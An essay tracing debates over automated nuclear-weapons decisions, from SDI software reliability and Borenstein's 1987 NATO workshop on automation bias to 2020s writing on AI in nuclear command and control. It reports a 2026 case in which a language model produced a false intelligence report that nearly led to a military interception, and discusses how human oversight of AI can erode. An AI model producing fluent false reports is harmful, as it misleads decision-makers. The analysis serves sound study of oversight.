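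Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, replied in a letter published in the Bulletin in January 1985. Borning cites the letter but does not describe its argument. Cooper's outlook is clearer from a Senate hearing in April 1984, which Computers and People quotes from the Los Angeles Times. Officials had acknowledged that a space-based defence might have to act before the White House could decide. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

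The critics' case had weaknesses. None of the three projects would have decided whether to fire nuclear missiles, and Finn and DuPont report that DARPA's managers included the military applications largely to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. But the critics had some basis for connecting the programme to nuclear war, because DARPA's own plan gave defence against nuclear missiles as a case where "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely.

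The argument about common sense was also partly a claim about the AI of 1984, which the authors said had less of it than a small child. Better AI could weaken that claim, but it would still have no experience of a nuclear war to learn from, and its designers could not test it in one.

### Why Parnas resigned

In 1967, two years before the main American debate over antimissile systems, President Johnson and Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences of doubtful quality would only upset mutual deterrence. According to The New York Review of Books, this led to a 1972 treaty that limited each country to two antimissile sites, later one, and prohibited space-based systems. Johnson and McNamara's objection was about how an enemy would respond to a defence, while the dispute in the 1980s was more about whether anyone could trust the defence to work.

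Critics of SDI first focused on its lasers and sensors, and Time's *Computers* noted that they had largely overlooked the software until recently. The main papers on the software appeared outside the Bulletin. Jonathan Jacky wrote about it in The Atlantic in June 1985, and Scientific American published Herbert Lin's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that December.

The best-known critic was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising the SDI organisation on computing. His resignation letter came with eight short essays, which American Scientist published that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas wrote that his reasons for resigning were technical and that he had no general objection to weapons research.

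He first explained why software is less reliable than a bridge or a radio. Engineers can describe most traditional products with continuous functions, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, and engineers can learn a lot about the cases in between from a few tests. In a program, changing a single digit can make the computer follow a completely different path. Testing every path through a large program is infeasible. If a program's behaviour depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking a million of them every second would take about 36 years.

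Programmers normally deal with this by trial and error. They release a program once they are finding few new mistakes, and they repair the rest as users run into them. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and he knew of programmers who flew by helicopter to navy ships to make repairs. A missile defence's first real battle would last about an hour, which would leave no time to find and repair mistakes this way.

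The Soviet Union could also change the characteristics of its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack, and SDI's software would have to recognise them using whichever sensors and communication links had survived. The designers therefore could not write a specification they could trust, and without one they could not prove the program correct. Parnas added that the programs he had seen proved correct were all under 500 lines long, while a Pentagon study estimated SDI's at 6 to 10 million. Proof methods have improved greatly since then, but they still need a specification.

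Parnas did not expect AI to help. He found that the rules in expert systems were usually inconsistent and incomplete. For some of SDI's tasks there were no specialists to ask, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. He wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

### The replies

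John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that this went far beyond what computer science could show. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that no principle of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable. His example was AT&T's telephone switching software, which he put at close to 50 million lines. In notes made ten days earlier, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he had described it as about as long as the 10 million lines predicted for SDI. He also said there that it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

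McCarthy proposed to test SDI's programs in simulated battles harder than any real one, and to use mathematical proofs for the parts that simulation could not cover. He also pointed out that nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons, so any estimate of the program's size was a guess. He accused the critics of exaggerating their expertise to help the campaign against SDI.

He was right that there is no such principle, but Parnas did not need one to argue that nobody could be confident, before the system was needed, that it would work. The telephone network is a weak counterexample, because engineers can watch it carry millions of real calls and repair it the next day, and few callers are trying to destroy it. A simulated battle, however severe, includes only the problems its programmers have imagined.

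McCarthy's stronger argument was that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. The panel that Parnas had left took a similar view in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that the necessary software was feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years. The panel expected early versions to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, not to give a near-perfect defence. This was a much easier goal than Reagan's, which was to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

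The panel still called battle management the "paramount" problem in strategic defence and criticised designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards. It preferred groups of weapons that worked with little central coordination. Each group's software would be simpler, and engineers could test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also recommended dividing the work into smaller programs.

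How much this would help depends on whether the parts fail independently. The panel assumed at least three layers of defence, which would attack missiles as they rose, as they crossed space and as they came down. If each layer stops 80 per cent of what reaches it and 10,000 warheads are launched, 2,000 get past the first layer, 400 past the second and 80 past the third. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared error disables all three layers at once, the average number that get through rises from 80 to 576, because in one case in 20 all 10,000 get through.

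Borning, drawing on Parnas, doubted that the battle stations in the Eastport design would be independent. A station that worked alone would have to do everything the whole system does, so its program would still be complex and untested in battle. The stations would also affect one another, since they would need to share data to track targets and pick out decoys, and one station could confuse another's sensors by destroying a warhead. The design would probably have made the software easier to write and repair, but its designers could not have confirmed that the stations were independent without something close to a real battle.

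### Missing an attack and starting on a false one

Borning identified two serious ways a finished missile defence system could fail. It could miss a real attack, which would be disastrous if the government had given up other protection or taken risks because it trusted the system. It could also start up when there was no attack.

Activating the defence by mistake could also have been dangerous, even though interceptors fired at nothing do not destroy a city. Some of the proposed weapons were lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Others would have been launched on missiles from submarines, and Soviet radar operators could have mistaken those missiles for an attack. If the defence was connected to the rest of the nuclear forces, its activation could also have put those forces on alert, and Soviet forces might then have responded.

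To hit missiles while their engines were burning, the missile defence system had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. The officers who dismissed the false alert of 3 June 1980 needed at least three minutes, so they would have been too late to stop the system from responding to a false alarm.

Designers could make false starts rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the system acted, but unless the sensors improved, the system would then be more likely to miss a real attack or respond too late. General James Abrahamson, the head of the SDI organisation, suggested to Congress that important parts of the system should be under automatic control only during a crisis. This would prevent accidents in quiet times but, as Borning objected, it would also switch on an untested system when a false start was most likely to lead to war.

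### What became of the two programmes

Strategic Computing ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, according to Finn and DuPont. It gave way to work on high-performance computers, and the chapter on its last years in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is called "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". In 1989 the computer scientist Nathaniel Borenstein wrote in the Bulletin about how far people should rely on a machine's advice, a question that outlasted the programme.

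SDI cost about $22 billion over eight years, and Jacky records in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the space-based defence was never built. The project also faced unsolved problems with its weapons and sensors, and the Cold War was ending, so the outcome was not clearly a victory for Parnas. No program for the complete system was ever finished, so nobody learned whether it would have worked.

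Building the system might not have settled the dispute either. Twenty years in orbit without activating by mistake would have been good evidence of how it behaved in peacetime, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a crisis, and almost no evidence of how many warheads it would stop.

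## Human approval of machine advice, from 1989 to the Bulletin's writing on AI

SDI's computers would have had to act before anyone could stop them. Most military computers of the 1980s, however, only supplied information or advice, and a person made the decision. *My life as a NATO collaborator*, published in the Bulletin in April 1989, argues that this safeguard could disappear without anyone removing it. Nathaniel Borenstein, who worked on computer help systems at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in the article a September 1987 NATO workshop on how people used command computers.

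Borenstein was a pacifist and planned to decline the invitation. He told the moderator of his panel, Lieutenant Commander David Blower, that he thought some of NATO's ideas were extremely dangerous. Blower answered that this was a reason to come. About 50 people met at Berchtesgaden in the Bavarian Alps and divided into four panels. Borenstein joined the one on training and help.

### Training on the live machine

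Command systems were then very hard to use. Laurie Wing, a retired British air commodore, told Borenstein that an officer who wanted to count the aircraft at a base had to type something like "DD c=b 27 a16". Most senior officers were reluctant to rely on such systems in a crisis, which Borenstein thought sensible. His job was to make programs easier to use, but he knew that a program that looks simple to its user is usually more complex inside, and often less reliable.

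One proposal was "embedded training", in which new users would practise on the actual command computer while it simulated a battle. Borenstein objected that the word "SIMULATION" at the top of the screen might be all that distinguished an exercise from a launch. An operator could forget which mode the machine was in. A programming error could also leave the word on the screen after the exercise, and the next user would think it safe to type anything.

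The simulator was another danger. Programmers usually take less care over a simulator than over the system it imitates, because a fault only delays training. But a program that goes badly wrong can disrupt other programs on the same machine. On a computer connected to missile launchers, the simulator would have to be as reliable as everything else, and Borenstein doubted that anyone would insist on this.

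The Bulletin accompanied the article with a note on the false alert of November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live displays. NORAD's officers saw a simulated attack that looked real, whereas Borenstein mainly feared the opposite mistake, in which an operator gave a real order thinking it was practice. A training computer with no connection to the live system would guard against both.

### Advice that nobody refuses

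Borenstein worried that help systems might get operators used to asking the computer what to do and then doing it. He imagined a battle in which an operator has seconds to respond and presses "HELP", and the computer recommends pressing the red button. People had long resisted "closing the loop", which meant letting computers fire missiles without a human decision. But if people push the button whenever the computer advises it, he wrote, "the loop is closed almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

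As with the false warnings of 1979–80, the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often people accept its mistakes. An operator who always agrees does not reduce that risk. Occasionally refusing at random is little better, because it blocks correct advice at the same rate as wrong advice. The operator has to refuse more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right, which requires independent evidence, or the time and knowledge to check how the machine reached its conclusion.

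Borenstein thought that expert systems, the AI programs of the day, would make matters worse. Such a program could diagnose an illness from symptoms and test results without understanding what a patient was, so it could not detect an absurd conclusion. Nobody yet knew how to verify these programs or make them reliable.

At the workshop he asked a civilian who was building an AI help system whether it was more likely than a conventional one to give catastrophically wrong results. The man said it probably was, "if you were interested in that sort of question". The officers did take an interest in such questions. When another civilian dismissed one of Borenstein's concerns as too improbable to discuss, Blower replied that they had to consider anything that could go wrong, because a mistake would be so serious.

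The panel recommended avoiding embedded training entirely in some settings and called it potentially very dangerous in any case. It compromised on AI, saying that AI was not "yet" ready for these systems and recommending more money for research. Borenstein thought that most of the AI researchers knew this was intellectually dishonest. Few of them would have claimed that AI would soon be safe enough, but even fewer would tell the military, which paid for their work, that it might never be.

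His suspicion about the money is plausible, but "yet" was a fairer word than he allowed. Nobody could know in 1987 what AI would become, and today's language models can do a great deal that expert systems could not. His argument about deference still holds because it applies to good machines as well as bad ones. If a system gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and an officer consults it once a week, he will first see it make a mistake after about 19 years on average. By then he will have had good reason to trust it and no practice in refusing its advice.

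### Deference, speed and false reports in the AI era

The Bulletin took up the same worry in the 2020s. Peter Rautenbach, a member of the Canadian branch of the Pugwash disarmament movement, stated it in the title of *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe* (2023). That July the magazine published *'Artificial Escalation'* (2023), about a short film made for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear command systems to get better information and more time, and events get out of control.

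According to the article, the most realistic way to lose control of AI is for people to hand over control willingly "under the illusion that they still have it". This is very close to Borenstein's closed loop. The article adds that people need to understand how a machine reaches its decisions before they defy it. An officer under stress can hardly be expected to understand an AI system better than its designers do.

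Researchers call this tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias. Borenstein's red button was hypothetical, but later writers could cite real weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were in the loop. It also cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, lacked the time to check its recommendations. These cases show that human approval can fail to stop a machine's mistake, but NORAD's officers, who had other sensors to consult, rejected the computers' warnings in 1979 and 1980.

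Leaders had little time to decide in the Cold War because missiles were fast. The newer articles add a fear that computers on both sides will speed up the decisions themselves. *'Artificial Escalation'* compares opposing military AI systems to the trading programs whose interaction briefly crashed the American stock market in 2010. Andrei Gromyko described the same kind of escalation in 1958, with each side taking the other's bombers as proof of an attack, but AI systems would react in seconds. Share prices recovered most of their losses that day, but cities destroyed in a nuclear war could not recover so quickly.

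In October 2026 Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin wrote *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* for the Bulletin. They argue that current AI could help start a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Borenstein had earlier complained of information overload in NATO's decision support systems, which typically held "more data than a human can digest in a lifetime".

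Language models can now produce false inputs, as a case from the spring of 2026 shows. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that a false report had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It described a Chinese ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

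Unlike the false alerts at NORAD, the report did not warn of an attack on the United States, but its error was in one respect harder to catch. The failed chip of June 1980 produced numbers with no logical pattern, which helped the duty officers doubt them. A language model can write a false report as fluently as a true one, so a reader has to check where the information came from.

### What a duty officer could check

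The June 1980 alerts also suggest what people do when a display and the sensors disagree. A 2023 reconstruction based on the Senate report and declassified papers is more critical of the duty officers than Borning was. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had one set of displays showing NORAD's analysis and another showing data directly from some of the sensors. Yet SAC ordered its crews to their bombers about two minutes after the first false reading.

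After three minutes NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack, and after 15 it assessed the information as false. Even so, nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. The senators accepted that this was a way to end the episode and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the reconstruction, that explanation is too generous. When the fault recurred on 6 June, SAC continued its alert for 13 minutes after the conference on the warning ended.

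According to the reconstruction, a human in the loop guarantees little, because officers follow checklists whose designers assumed that a Soviet attack could come at any minute. This argument is persuasive about procedures but weaker about launch decisions. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and SAC may have considered it a minor precaution against a warning it mostly disbelieved.

In 1980 an officer who doubted his screen could telephone NORAD and ask the people who had analysed the data. If the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment, NORAD's staff might not have been able to tell him how the system had reached it.

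In Borenstein's time, engineers could trace an expert system's advice back to its rules, even if the rules were bad. Most current AI uses neural networks, which contain no such rules. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read off from them why the network produced a particular warning. Chatham House warns that a false positive from such a network could have devastating consequences.

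An officer who can still see the radar and satellite data separately does not need to understand the network, because he can notice when its output conflicts with the data. The danger is greater if the network combines all the sensor data and the officer sees only the result, because he then has no independent evidence for deciding whether to approve it.

Neural networks also need examples to learn from. In 1979 and 1980 the American command centres held more than 3,000 Missile Display Conferences, all of them about real physical signals. The United States therefore has many records of events that were not attacks, but nobody has a record of a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to simulate one, and *'Artificial Escalation'* points out that they would have incomplete information about the enemy's capabilities. Chatham House adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data. SDI's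 critics had raised much the same objection to software that nobody could test in a real battle. With a neural network, the designers' mistaken assumptions can enter through the simulated examples as well as through the specification.

### The case for using AI in early warning

Some writers who worry about AI also think it could prevent mistakes. Five months before his Bulletin article, Rautenbach argued in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis. He also warned that its weaknesses could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin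 finds possible benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair.

The false alarms of June 1980 give this case some support. A program that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data would have found the contradiction at once, and one that predicted failures might have identified the faulty chip beforehand. Programs also avoid the risk Dumas feared, that people on duty might be drunk or bored. But comparing messages with sensor data needs only simple software, so this example supports automatic checks more than AI in particular.

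The benefit also depends on how people respond to a better machine. The earlier illustration assumed four serious false warnings a year, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that people would accept each one. Suppose AI cuts the number of these false warnings to one a year. If officers remain as sceptical as before, the risk falls by three quarters. But if they trust the new system more and their chance of accepting a false warning rises to 1 in 1,000, the risk is two and a half times the original figure.

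The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, therefore wants leaders to have both control over the final decision and tools for assessing an AI system's conclusions. A stricter rule would let AI cast doubt on a warning but never issue one. Its mistakes would then tend to make people dismiss a real attack rather than believe in a false one. This would still be a serious failure, but Schelling's 1960 argument implies that a country with submarines that can retaliate later could survive it better than one that depends on launching at once.

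### Government promises and the Doomsday Clock

Governments have mostly promised that a person will make the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* discusses the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on the need for human judgment in nuclear launches. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already called for humans "in the loop". The association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase has historically covered three jobs: checking the information from warning systems, dealing with technical faults and deciding whether to launch.

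A promise about the final decision covers only the last of these jobs. A president could keep the sole power to order a launch and still rely on a picture of events that software put together. Borenstein's objection applies to any such promise that leaves out who checks the machine's advice and how.

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board made this point in January 2026, when it set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. The Clock is the magazine's symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. In its section on *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board reported that the head of US Strategic Command, which now controls American nuclear forces, had said a human would always make the final decision but AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support it. The board answered that even then "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems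 could present a serious danger".

The main statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report a more urgent warning from a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican, where participants thought the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control. Lin points out that agreements on the subject would be hard to verify, and suggests that countries also limit their own use of AI.

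In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026), Singer thinks that the alarm has gone too far and cites fear of AI in nuclear decisions as the reason the Clock moved. This overstates AI's role, since the board's statement gives much more space to the arms race, regional wars, climate change and biological threats. Singer also cites the agreement between Biden and Xi and a section of the US defence act for 2025. Such commitments are a good answer to the fear that a government will let a computer launch missiles by itself, but not to the fear that people will approve whatever the computer recommends.

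### Resemblance and influence

The later articles repeat much of what the Bulletin printed in the 1980s, but seem to draw on other sources. *'Artificial Escalation'* mentions neither Borenstein nor the Cold War false alerts, and relies on recent work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and an American commission on AI. The Clock statement calls Golden Dome, the missile defence planned by the Trump administration, "essentially round two" of SDI, but does not cite the old arguments about SDI's software.

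In the Bulletin's *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons* (2022), Zachary Kallenborn argues from the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of an American attack in September 1983. Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only a handful of missiles, the satellite system was new and radar did not confirm the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Kallenborn writes that a machine programmed to respond automatically would have started a nuclear war. That is true only of a machine with the power to launch. Petrov did not have that power, since his job was to report to his superiors. His reasons for doubt are more useful, because two of them came from outside the system that gave the warning.

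Herbert Lin is the clearest link between the two periods. He wrote about missile-defence software in Scientific American in December 1985 and co-wrote the Bulletin's October 2026 article on AI and nuclear war.
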